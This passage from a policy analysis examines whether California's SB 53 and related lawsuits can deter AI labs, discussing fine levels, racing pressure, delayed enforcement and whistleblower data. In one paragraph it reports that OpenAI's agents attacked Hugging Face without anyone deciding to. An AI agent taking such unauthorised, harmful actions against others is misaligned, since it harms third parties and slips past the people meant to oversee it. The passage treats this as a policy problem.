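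SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far too low for either case unless a court counts each unapproved experiment separately. Bonta's lawsuit relies on a different law, with penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. At that rate, it would take 4,600 violations to reach $23 million. Xinhua reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. That remedy would deter better because it grows with the company's gain, although it would be hard to determine how much of a lab's profit came from one forbidden experiment.

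Delay weakens deterrence most when companies are racing. A manager who thinks that a few months' lead will decide which company dominates the industry may accept a fine three years later as a cost of winning. She may also have changed jobs by then. Beri and Baker recommend penalties high enough to offset the expected gain from breaking the law, but no fine could deter a company that expected to become too powerful to punish. In that case, the state would have to be able to stop the work while it was going on.

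Their cases also suggest that the risk of exposure is often not enough to deter breaches. At least 67% involved an organisation that a whistleblower had already reported, and at least 53% involved one that a whistleblower would report again. Most of these organisations were very large, so somebody was likely to report something sooner or later. The sample also leaves out any organisation that behaved well because it feared a report, so it can't show how many breaches that fear prevented.

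Fear of punishment also deters only people who know they are taking a risk. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have decided to attack Hugging Face. A large penalty might have persuaded the company to watch its agents more closely, but the fear of being reported by a colleague could not have prevented the agents' attack unless someone had known it was coming.

Finally, companies and their staff have to believe that the state will act. Many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would. The Attorney General's annual summaries of covered employees' reports, due from January 2027, could help, as could the Office of Emergency Services' similar summaries of critical safety incidents. But the law requires only anonymised, aggregated information, and neither office has to state how many reports led to an investigation or how long a whistleblower waited for one.
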